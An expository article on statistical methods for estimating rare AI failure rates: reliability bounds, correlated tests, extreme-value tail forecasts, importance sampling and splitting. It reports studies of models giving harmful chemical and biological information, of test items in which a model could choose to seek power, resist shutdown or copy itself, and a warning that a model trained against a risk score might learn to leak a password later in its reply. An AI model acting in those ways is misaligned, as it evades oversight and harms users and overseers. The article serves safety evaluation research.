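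Strong prior knowledge could shorten the test, but nearly all the confidence would then have to come from that knowledge. After 1,000 hours of testing, an observer can support a median time to failure of a million hours only if they essentially believed that figure beforehand. A good development record adds little. If ten earlier projects using the same method all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%.

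Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. They also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate the improvement seen as developers fix bugs. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

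In Butler and Finelli's calculations, testing takes much less time if a system receives inputs slowly in use but evaluators can test it quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, meeting the same requirement takes 16 days. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight-control software handles about ten inputs or more per second. It is relevant to language models, though, because they can answer many test queries in parallel. For them, 3 million tests may be feasible, although billions may not be. If people send 2.5 billion messages a day, a bound of one failure per day requires about 7.5 billion tests without a failure, which is as many messages as people send in three days.

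In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that the trustworthiness of the test setup and of the method for judging outputs then becomes a more important source of doubt. In an AI evaluation, that method is the grader. If the grader misses half of all failures, a run of n tests with no detected failures supports an upper bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. However many tests there are, the bound applies only to the distribution of uses they represent.

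Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that, in their earlier paper, they had meant that the lowest failure probability anyone can validate for software depends on the system, the available evidence and the required confidence. Other authors had often cited the paper for fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per use.

Some practitioners respond to this argument by rejecting failure probabilities for design faults, preferring to require good engineering practice. Others argue that because one in a billion cannot be demonstrated, aircraft software should continue to be certified without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both, because choosing between sets of practices still requires an estimate of how often the resulting systems fail. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends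 statistical testing for validation at its most demanding level, even though it describes demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way as very difficult.

### Related tests and effective sample size

All these calculations assume independent tests, but evaluation sets often contain groups of similar questions. Ten versions of one prompt with different names and numbers tell an evaluator less than ten unrelated prompts. If each group has v tests and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, the variance of the observed failure rate is larger than for independent tests by the factor

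1 + (v − 1)ρ

Survey statisticians call this the design effect. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on language-model benchmarks. For versions of the same mathematics problem, ρ was 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems, 10 from each of 10 templates, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time. Coding tasks from the same software repository were much less alike (ρ was about 0.04).

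Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 clean tests, 10 versions of each of 1,000 templates, and ρ is 0.74. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the effective sample size is about 1,300. The rule of three then gives a bound of 23 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. With the same grouping, a bound of one in a million would require about 23 million clean tests.

The design effect describes variance, so using it in the rule of three is only an approximation. It also requires a value for ρ, which an evaluator can't estimate from a run with no failures. Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the intervals to match, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for average success on a single attempt. For whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage was as low as 76%. Failing all 16 attempts is rarer than failing one, so an evaluator should be wary of using a ρ measured on common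 failures for rare ones.

The evaluator can get a safer bound without estimating ρ by counting each template as a single test that fails if any of its versions fails. If the templates are independent draws from the distribution of uses, 1,000 templates with no failures bound the probability that a template fails at 3 in 1,000. The same bound applies to the failure rate of a single version, because a template fails whenever one of its versions does.

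More elaborate models can handle groups when some failures have been observed. In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size, and that the usual correction to the standard error was not enough for small benchmarks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extend conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly change conservative results.

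Sampling many answers to the same query creates groups too. Suppose 1 in 100,000 queries always causes a failure and all others are safe. An evaluator who draws 1,000 queries and samples 1,000 answers to each gets a million results, with a 99% chance that none is a failure. Treating the results as independent then gives a bound of 3 in a million, but the true rate is 10 in a million. Sampling more answers to the same 1,000 queries would lower the bound further, but the evaluator would be no more likely to find a query that causes failures.

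## Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Sampling many answers to one query measures that query's elicitation probability, though it cannot find dangerous queries that the test set lacks. Suppose one query has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 and another has one in a trillion. If an evaluator samples a single answer to each, both will almost certainly pass, but the probabilities show that only the first is a near miss.

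Even when a test produces no failures, the evaluator can learn about the tail by measuring how likely each query was to produce one. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the tenth riskiest has 0.0001. Sampling one answer per query would probably have produced no failures, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. With the measured probabilities, the evaluator can also see how quickly the risk rises toward the most dangerous queries and use that to estimate the elicitation probability of the riskiest of 100,000 queries.

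If the failure is one fixed sentence, a single pass through the model gives its probability. For a broader kind of failure, the evaluator has to sample and grade many answers to each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that importance sampling can reduce how many answers are needed.

### The score and the straight line

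Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, from −2.22 at p = 0.0001 to −1.93 at 0.001 and 0.37 at 0.5. Every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so a probability forecast made on this scale can never exceed 1.

Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this fraction is a straight line:

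log S(ψ) = aψ + b

An evaluator estimates a and b by least squares from the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds, which is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

A simplified forecast needs only two points. Suppose the top 1% of queries reach an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the top 0.1% reach 10⁻³. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of ¾. A straight line in the score means the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the queries become ten times rarer. The exponent is then 2.25 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.69 for the worst of 100,000. The latter gives a probability of about 0.02, which is 20 times the highest probability in a test of 1,000 queries. Extrapolating the logarithm of p itself would give 0.1 for 100,000 queries and impossible values above 1 for more than a million.

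Many moderately risky queries can together contribute more to the risk than the single worst one, because the failure rate is the average elicitation probability over all queries. If users send each of the 100,000 queries once, the same line implies about 0.5 expected failures from the top 1% of them, and so about a 40% chance of at least one. The worst query contributes only 0.02 of that 0.5.

### Forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries

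Jones and colleagues tested the method on two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and on the base models behind them. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, another model wrote 100,000 queries asking for harmful information. The target behaviour was one fixed sentence containing that information. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, with both this tail fit and the Gaussian baseline.

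Measured in powers of ten, the average error was 1.7 for the tail fit and 2.4 for the Gaussian, or factors of about 50 and 250. The Gaussian underestimated the probability in 72% of cases, against 34% for the tail fit, and its underestimates were usually larger. Even so, the tail fit was within a factor of ten of the true value only 72% of the time.

The tail fit's advantage over the Gaussian depended on having enough test queries. With 100 test queries and a deployment of 10,000, the errors were almost equal, at 2.15 for the tail fit and 2.10 for the Gaussian. With 1,000 test queries, the errors were 1.29 for the tail fit and 2.03 for the Gaussian.

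The researchers also forecast how many queries exceed a given elicitation probability, and the probability of at least one failure if the model answers each query once. A second set of experiments used 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that give a model a role such as medical or business assistant. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was for the model to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

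| Quantity forecast | Average error of the tail fit, in powers of ten | Average error of the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: fraction of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information: at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: fraction of system prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.1 |

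The Gaussian did worst on the fractions, because a moderate error in a score becomes a very large error in how rare that score is. More data did not help; for harmful information, its error on the fraction rose from 3.3 with 100 test queries to 4.0 with 1,000. The tail fit was not always more accurate than the Gaussian. When the researchers combined the answers to ten multiple-choice questions, the two methods had similar errors for the worst system prompt.

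A fixed sentence is a narrow definition of failure, since a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a key term. The method's average error in predicting the worst query's probability was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for using the highest probability in the test set. The method also predicted three out of four times when the worst query's probability would pass 50% only in the larger set.

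All these deployments were small enough to simulate, at most 1,000 times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they did not test it at that scale.

### Block maxima and peaks over a threshold

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. In one of its two main approaches, called block maxima, an analyst divides the data into blocks of, say, 1,000 queries and keeps only the highest score in each. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as the blocks grow, the limit must be a Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull distribution. The central limit theorem is the analogous result for averages.

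Block maxima waste data, because the second-highest score in one block may be higher than the maximum of another. The other approach, peaks over a threshold, keeps every value above a high threshold. Under the same conditions, the amount y by which a value exceeds the threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, determines how the tail ends:

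- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls as a power of y. Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom has a shape of 1/3.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail.
- If ξ is negative, the tail stops at an upper limit, σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

The line that Jones and colleagues fit is the case ξ = 0, which belongs to the Gumbel family. The theory allows this shape but does not guarantee it. Jones and colleagues expect it by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They suggest that searching through more queries for a high elicitation probability resembles running an optimisation for longer, but this similarity only supports the shape and does not prove it.

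The forecast depends heavily on the shape. In the simplified example, curves with shapes of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 can all pass through the two observed points. For the worst of 100,000 queries, they give elicitation probabilities of 0.006, 0.02 and 0.12.

Ten scores are too few to tell which is right. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses a classical formula in which the standard error of an estimated shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. For ten values and a shape near zero, the standard error is about 0.32, so −0.2 and 0.2 are both within one standard error of zero. Fixing the shape at zero makes the forecast steadier, but its accuracy then depends on an assumption that we can barely test with ten scores.

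### Why the Gaussian forecast was too low

A Gaussian also has a shape parameter of zero, so its maxima approach the same Gumbel family that the tail fit assumes. Its thin tail is therefore only part of the problem. The other part is that its centre and width are fitted to all the scores, most of which come from ordinary queries.

The simplified example shows the two effects separately. A Gaussian that passes through the same two points, the top 1% and the top 0.1%, has a mean score of −3.1 and a standard deviation of 0.38. It forecasts 0.012 for the worst of 100,000 queries, which is not far below the line's 0.02. Suppose instead that the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.30, because ordinary queries are more alike than the tail suggests. A Gaussian with that standard deviation and the same mean forecasts 0.002. This second Gaussian is also visibly wrong within the test set. It puts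 the top 1% of queries at 0.000016, but the evaluator measured 0.0001.

More test queries would give more precise estimates of the mean and standard deviation, but they wouldn't make the fitted Gaussian's tail more accurate. A Laplace approximation to the distribution of scores would be even less suited to estimating the tail, because it would use only the curvature at the most common score.

If the scores really are Gaussian, the straight line overstates the risk. A line through the top 1% and the top 0.1% of a Gaussian puts the one-in-100,000 level at 4.62 standard deviations, but the correct figure is 4.26. Only about one value in 500,000 is above 4.62.

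This error shrinks slowly. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025) recounts a 1979 proof that the distribution of the largest of n Gaussian values approaches the Gumbel distribution at a rate of 1/log n, and that no choice of rescaling improves on this. Going from 1,000 values to a million only halves 1/log n. *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (2020), an introductory review, compares simulated Gaussian maxima with the Gumbel limit and finds visible differences for samples of 100 and 1,000. Maxima from some other distributions converge much faster. *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) shows that the speed can range from almost immediate to logarithmic within each of the three families that maxima can approach. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the family alone whether 1,000 queries are enough.

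### Fitting a line to ten points

In a test set of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores range in rarity from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, a factor of 10. A forecast for 100,000 queries extends the line by another factor of 100, which is twice as far on a log scale.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the error of this forecast. Even if the tail is exactly straight, the forecast has some error because the ten scores vary from one test set to the next. With 44 test queries and 891 deployment queries, the typical error is as large as the change in the score from multiplying the number of queries by about 25. Some of this error is unavoidable because the worst query in a deployment is itself random.

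The fit also has an upward bias. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 score, but its true rarity varies and averages about 1 in 1,800 on a log scale. The gap is smaller for the scores below it, so the line climbs too quickly. If the tail is exactly straight and the deployment is 100 times the size of the test set, the average forecast is about right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates, and why their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

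An overestimate is the safer error, but this bias is not a dependable safety margin because its size changes with the number of points and the length of the extrapolation, and a tail that bends the other way can cancel it. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias exactly for a straight tail, so an evaluator can then add a margin deliberately.

Using more than ten scores reduces the noise but brings in less risky queries, whose scores may not lie on the same line. Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to 500 scores instead of 10, using real conversations. When they scored responses by how improbable their tokens were on average, this made the average overestimate about six times larger. When they scored responses by length, it turned an overestimate into an underestimate. An evaluator can at least repeat the forecast with different numbers of scores and report how much it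 changes.

### Newer models and missing kinds of query

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on eleven newer open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 85,601 real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. The behaviour they tested for was starting the response with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low for every model at some deployment size. At each model's worst size, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

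These results are less favourable than the original ones, but the experiments differ in the models, prompts, behaviour and size of the test sets. On other measures, the forecasts erred in the opposite direction. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the average forecast was too high for four of five scores. They think three of these were probably too high because the scores approach an upper limit, where the true tail flattens but the line keeps rising. For the probability of an offensive first word, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000.

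A more serious error arises when a rare kind of query is missing from the test set. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an attack that always works. A test set of 1,000 contains no such query 90% of the time, while a deployment of a million contains about 100. In the simplified example, the line forecasts an elicitation probability of about 0.05 for the worst of a million queries, but the true value is 1. The ordinary queries can lie perfectly on the line and still carry no information about the attack, so adding more points to the fit or estimating the shape parameter does not help.

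The method also needs near misses. If one exact phrase triggers a failure that otherwise has almost no probability, the elicitation probabilities of similar queries would give no warning of it.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasts from the test set to the deployment. To keep the model from becoming riskier, they use only the parts of each update that would lower a risk score. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely.

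The same training damaged the models when used with the toxic prompts. Replies to ordinary questions became unusable, and most consisted of asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, for example if a model learns to leak the password later in its reply. They recommend checking the trained model with measurements that the training did not use.

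### The tail of severity

Failures also differ in how much harm they do, and an evaluator can apply the same theory to severity. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study the probability that a response reaches a given severity when prompts come from a stated distribution. Their examples are extremely long responses and repetitive ones, which both waste computing power.

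The shape parameter matters even more here, because losses can span many orders of magnitude. Suppose one in 10,000 uses of an AI agent causes a loss of more than $1,000, and the excess follows a generalised Pareto distribution with a scale of $1,000. With a shape of 0.5, a billion uses would cause about 39 losses above $100,000. With a shape of 0.3 they would cause about one, and with a shape of zero practically none. If the evaluator has seen 100 losses above $1,000, an estimated shape near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.15, so the evaluator can't reliably distinguish 0.5 from 0.3.

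Zhou tested whether the shape parameter can reveal differences between models that averages miss. Four open models each completed 30,000 prompts, and the classifier Detoxify scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1. No pair of models met the criteria Zhou had set in advance for a positive result. Only one pair had similar enough average toxicity, both overall and among the worst tenth of completions, for a fair comparison. The study therefore can't rule out such differences in general, but it shows how easily an evaluator could find false ones.

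In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, only 100 of which scored above the threshold, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the shape was 0.907 without the noise and 0.916 with it. A standard goodness-of-fit test had not rejected the pilot's fits. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold for each, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the top 5%. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many.

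The choice of threshold produced another false result. Zhou tried five thresholds, and at one of them two models appeared to differ clearly in shape. The difference did not hold at neighbouring thresholds, so an evaluator who reported only the threshold where it appeared would have published noise as a real difference.

The shapes near 0.9 were misleading because a positive shape describes a tail with no upper limit, and a toxicity score can't exceed 1. When Zhou converted the scores to log odds, which have no upper limit, and used the top 1%, the estimated shapes fell to between −0.18 and 0, and the generalised Pareto distribution fitted all four models. But the distribution fitted none of the models when the score was based on how improbable each completion was, even though that score also has no upper limit.

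A better statistical fit also doesn't make the score a better measure of harm. Detoxify scored a fictional murder threat, a sports fan's rant and a quoted argument between strangers above 0.995, all within 0.003 of one another. An evaluator extrapolating from those scores would be forecasting the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, which is a poor guide to how much harm the text could do.

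## Sampling methods that make rare failures common

When failures are rare, measuring a query's elicitation probability directly requires sampling and grading an enormous number of answers. Importance sampling and splitting reduce that number by making failures common during the test and then correcting the estimate for the change.

### The cost of plain sampling

Plain sampling draws N answers from the model and counts the failures. If each answer fails with probability P, the relative standard error of the observed fraction is

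√((1 − P)/(NP))

This relative error is close to 1/√(NP) when P is small. NP is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. Seeing that many one-in-a-million failures takes about 100 million answers. For one-in-a-billion failures it takes about 100 billion, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Measuring a rate with 10% relative error takes about 30 times as many answers as bounding it by the rule of three.

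Many failures are too rare to show up in a normal test but common enough to matter. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without using jailbreaks to get round safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at every step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on single answers but reached only 64% with repeated sampling, so testing one answer per request would have missed this difference between the models. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 18%.

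### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the answers from a different model, called the proposal, which is usually a version of the model under test that fails more often. Each failure is then weighted by its probability under the model under test divided by its probability under the proposal, so it counts for less than one if the proposal made it likelier.

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the grader counts x as a failure and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is a sum over all possible answers:

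P = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

The second form is an average over the proposal's answers. The evaluator can therefore sample N answers from the proposal, give each failure the weight w = p(x)/q(x) and every other answer a weight of zero, and average the weights. A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so anyone who can see those probabilities in both models can easily calculate the weights. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can.

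Suppose the original model fails once in a million answers, and the proposal makes every failing answer 500,000 times more likely, so it fails half the time. Each failure then has a weight of 1/500,000, or 0.000002. About 50 of 100 samples from the proposal will be failures, so the estimate will be about 50 × 0.000002 / 100, or one in a million. Its relative standard error is 10%. Sampling from the original model would take about 100 million samples to reach the same precision.

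The variance of the estimate is

(1/N) · (Σ p(x)² h(x)/q(x) − P²)

A perfect proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal P, and one sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing P, but it is a useful standard for judging others. Yang and colleagues divide the variance, relative to P², into two parts:

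(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the failure rate under the proposal, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures. χ² is zero if every failure becomes more likely by the same factor. In the example, r is one half and χ² is zero.

A proposal that makes some kinds of failure much more common than others can lose nearly all of the benefit. Suppose the original model's failures come in two equally likely kinds, and the proposal fails half the time, but 90% of its failures are of the first kind. Estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% then takes about 460 samples, instead of the 100 needed if the proposal produced both kinds equally often. If the proposal produces the second kind no more often than the original model does, the same precision takes about 50 million samples.

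### Splitting

Splitting needs no proposal. It breaks a rare event into a series of steps, each of which is fairly common once the previous one has happened:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

If a failure requires reaching six levels in turn, and each has a probability of 0.1 once the previous one is reached, the failure has a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. For a driving system in a simulator, the levels could be smaller and smaller gaps to the nearest car, ending with a collision. The evaluator runs many simulations, keeps those that reach the first level, restarts copies of them from that point with new random inputs, and repeats this for each later level.

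With n independent samples at each step, the relative variance of the product is about the sum of the relative variances of the six factors, which is 6 × 9/n = 54/n. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes 5,400 samples per step, or 32,400 in total. Real runs need more samples because copies of the same simulation resemble one another.

The failures of interest also have to pass through the levels. In this example, a car that drives into a wall with no other car nearby never does, so the procedure discards that run at the first step, even if the evaluator wants to count all crashes. Language models have no obvious equivalent of a shrinking gap, so an evaluator needs some other measure of how close an unfinished answer is to becoming a failure. Parulekar and Liu look for one in a model's activations.

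### Harmful answers from five open models

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests, with one proposal per model. For each request, they compared an estimate from up to 1,000 proposal samples with the fraction of harmful answers among 10,000 plain samples. The estimates generally agreed with those fractions and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating rates near 0.0001 took only 500 proposal samples. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain no failure 95% of the time.

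The comparison is least reliable at these lowest rates. A measured rate of 0.0001 means that plain sampling found one failure in 10,000 answers, so the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056, a factor of more than 200. The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no failures.

They then tested two less dangerous behaviours, flattering agreement with the user and made-up facts, on 20 ordinary questions each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

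Grading mistakes can distort the estimate more here than in plain sampling. A harmless answer that both models are equally likely to give has a weight of 1. If the grader wrongly flags one such answer among 1,000 samples, the mistake adds 0.001 to the estimate, which is 1,000 times a true rate of one in a million.

Because the estimates take so few samples, Angell and colleagues could study how much the wording of a request matters. They used another model to write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more persuasive. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording.

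Plain sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings were riskier than the original requests. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 answers to each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. But nobody could check the figure of 5 in a trillion by plain sampling, and it could be far too low if the proposal missed the ways Phi-4 is most likely to fail.

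The researchers also used the 7,725 rewordings to test prediction, putting 30% in a test set and treating the rest as a deployment. If a fraction F of queries have an elicitation probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1% of queries are above the threshold, the chance is 63% for 100 new queries. Predictions made from the test set with this formula closely matched the results in the deployment set.

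However, the split was random, so nearly all 309 requests had some rewordings in the test set. The experiment shows that the estimates hold for new wordings of familiar requests, but not how well they hold for new kinds of request. The method also takes F directly from the test queries without extreme value theory, so it cannot predict an elicitation probability higher than any in the test set.

### Newer methods

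Four other research groups have published methods for the same problem. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method related to splitting from molecular simulation. Yang and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling with a proposal that they improve over 300 rounds. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) covers models that have had safety fine-tuning. It measures failures in a version of the model where they are common and extrapolates back to the fine-tuned model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, the physicists Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply techniques for studying rare changes in physical systems.

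| Method | What it needs | What it was tested on | Rarest rate checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | Model weights and examples of the behaviour | Harmful requests, flattery, made-up facts | 1 in 10,000 |
| Weighted ensemble, Liu and colleagues | A score for unfinished answers, preferably with access to activations | Toxic stories, harmful requests | About 1 in 80,000 |
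| Iterative proposals, Yang and colleagues | Model weights and a signal that rises as the failure becomes likelier | 319 events, mostly the appearance of a chosen token | About 1 in a billion |
| Amplify, locate, estimate, Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | Security flaws in short pieces of code | A few in 100,000 |
| Statistical physics, Dorman and colleagues | A numerical score for complete answers | Readability and probability of children's stories | About 1 in 90,000, in a test by Yang and colleagues |

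In **weighted ensemble sampling**, the original model writes many answers in parallel and pauses at set points. Suppose there are 1,000 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them look likely to become failures. The method can replace those 10 with 500 copies that have a weight of 0.00002 each, and thin the other 990 down to 500 with larger weights. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail. Because each group keeps its total weight, this estimate is unbiased however the method decides which answers look promising, and a poor choice only makes it noisier.

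That noise can be large. On one story prompt with a toxicity rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version needed 2.2 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy, while a version guided only by the toxicity of the unfinished text needed 2.6 times more than plain sampling. The best version's average over 40 runs was within 4% of the reference rate, but the standard deviation of single runs was 1.6 times that rate. The reference rate came from about 13 failures in just over a million plain samples, so it has a relative standard error of about 28%.

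Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per run. In the three categories they highlight, the weighted ensemble's errors were between 14% and 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. These failures occurred at rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, which plain sampling can measure with a reasonable amount of compute.

**Iterative proposals.** Yang and colleagues have by far the best evidence for very rare events, because they chose events whose true probability they could compute another way. To find how often a given token appears in a text, they sampled ordinary texts from the original model and added up the probability it assigned to that token at each step, until the token first appeared. Every text contributes to this estimate, even if the token never appears in it. For the rarest tokens, with probabilities of a few in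 a billion or less, these reference estimates had standard errors below 2%.

For tokens with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in a 50-token text, about 1,100 samples were typically enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Preparing the proposal takes much more computation than drawing these samples, but the whole procedure still used less than 1/800 of the computation plain sampling would have needed.

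The preparation isn't worthwhile for more common events. For a sequence of three words that appeared in 0.26% of texts, the full procedure took about 60 times as much compute as plain sampling. The gains were also smaller for combinations of words than for single tokens. The two models tested had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the texts were at most 50 tokens long. A target token gives the method an obvious signal because the model outputs that token's probability at every step, but a harmful plan that develops over a long conversation may have no such signal.

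**Amplify, locate, estimate.** Reichherzer and colleagues use the models from before and after fine-tuning to define a range of increasingly failure-prone versions. They find a version that fails often but not almost always, and grade 1,024 of its answers. They assume that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly between this version and the fine-tuned model. If the amplified version fails 12% of the time and the rate falls by a factor of 5 with each step, the estimate for a fine-tuned model five steps away is 0.12/5⁵, about 4 in 100,000. They estimate the slope from the same 1,024 answers, using token probabilities to calculate how quickly each sampled failure becomes less likely.

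The tests used the model Qwen3-8B and coding mistakes that a program could detect, such as comparing two secret codes in a way that leaks information through timing. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. The method can be wrong because the line may bend between the amplified version and the fine-tuned one. On longer pieces of code, the two largest errors were an estimate 5 times too high and one about 8 times too low.

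Dorman and colleagues use a method from statistical physics. They start with a complete text, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They accept or reject the new text using a rule that favours extreme scores, and repeat this many times. They repeat the process with several strengths of preference, then combine all the samples, correcting for the preference in each. Their examples are children's stories from an 8-million-parameter model that are unusually hard to read, or that the model was unusually likely or unlikely to write.

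Yang and colleagues tried this approach on five of their token events, using 128,000 texts for each. The estimate was 3% too low for an event that occurs 60 times in 100,000 and 35% too low for one that occurs 1.1 times in 100,000. For the three rarer events, the method never found the token, so its estimate was zero. Yang and colleagues did not tune the method's settings for each event, so a specialist might get better estimates.

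### Missed routes to failure

Suppose a model can fail by two routes, A and B, each with a probability of one in a million, so the true failure rate is two in a million. The proposal takes route A half the time, but it takes route B no more often than the original model does.

An evaluator draws 1,000 samples from this proposal. About 500 are failures by route A, each with a weight of 2 in a million, so the estimate is one in a million. Its relative standard error is about 3%, which gives a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.06 in a million. The true value is two in a million, which is twice the estimate and far outside the interval. The interval is narrow because the evaluator calculates it from the weights of the sampled failures, which contain no information about route B.

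The estimate is still unbiased. Route B has a 0.1% chance of appearing among the 1,000 samples. If it does, that failure has a weight of 1, because the proposal has not amplified it, and adds 0.001 to the total, making the estimate about 500 times too high. Averaged over many repetitions, these rare overestimates exactly offset the usual underestimates, but an evaluator who runs the test once will almost certainly get an underestimate. If route B were 99 times as likely as route A, the usual estimate would be 100 times too low and look just as precise.

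Reichherzer and colleagues found errors like this in practice. In one coding task, they counted 21 failures directly, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000. Two importance-sampling estimates, from different proposals, were about 60 and 80 times too low, and the upper ends of their 95% intervals were at most 3% of the directly counted rate. None of the programs that failed in the direct count appeared among the failures from the amplified model. In another task, importance sampling gave an estimate 11 times too high, because a rare kind of failure happened to appear once with a very large weight.

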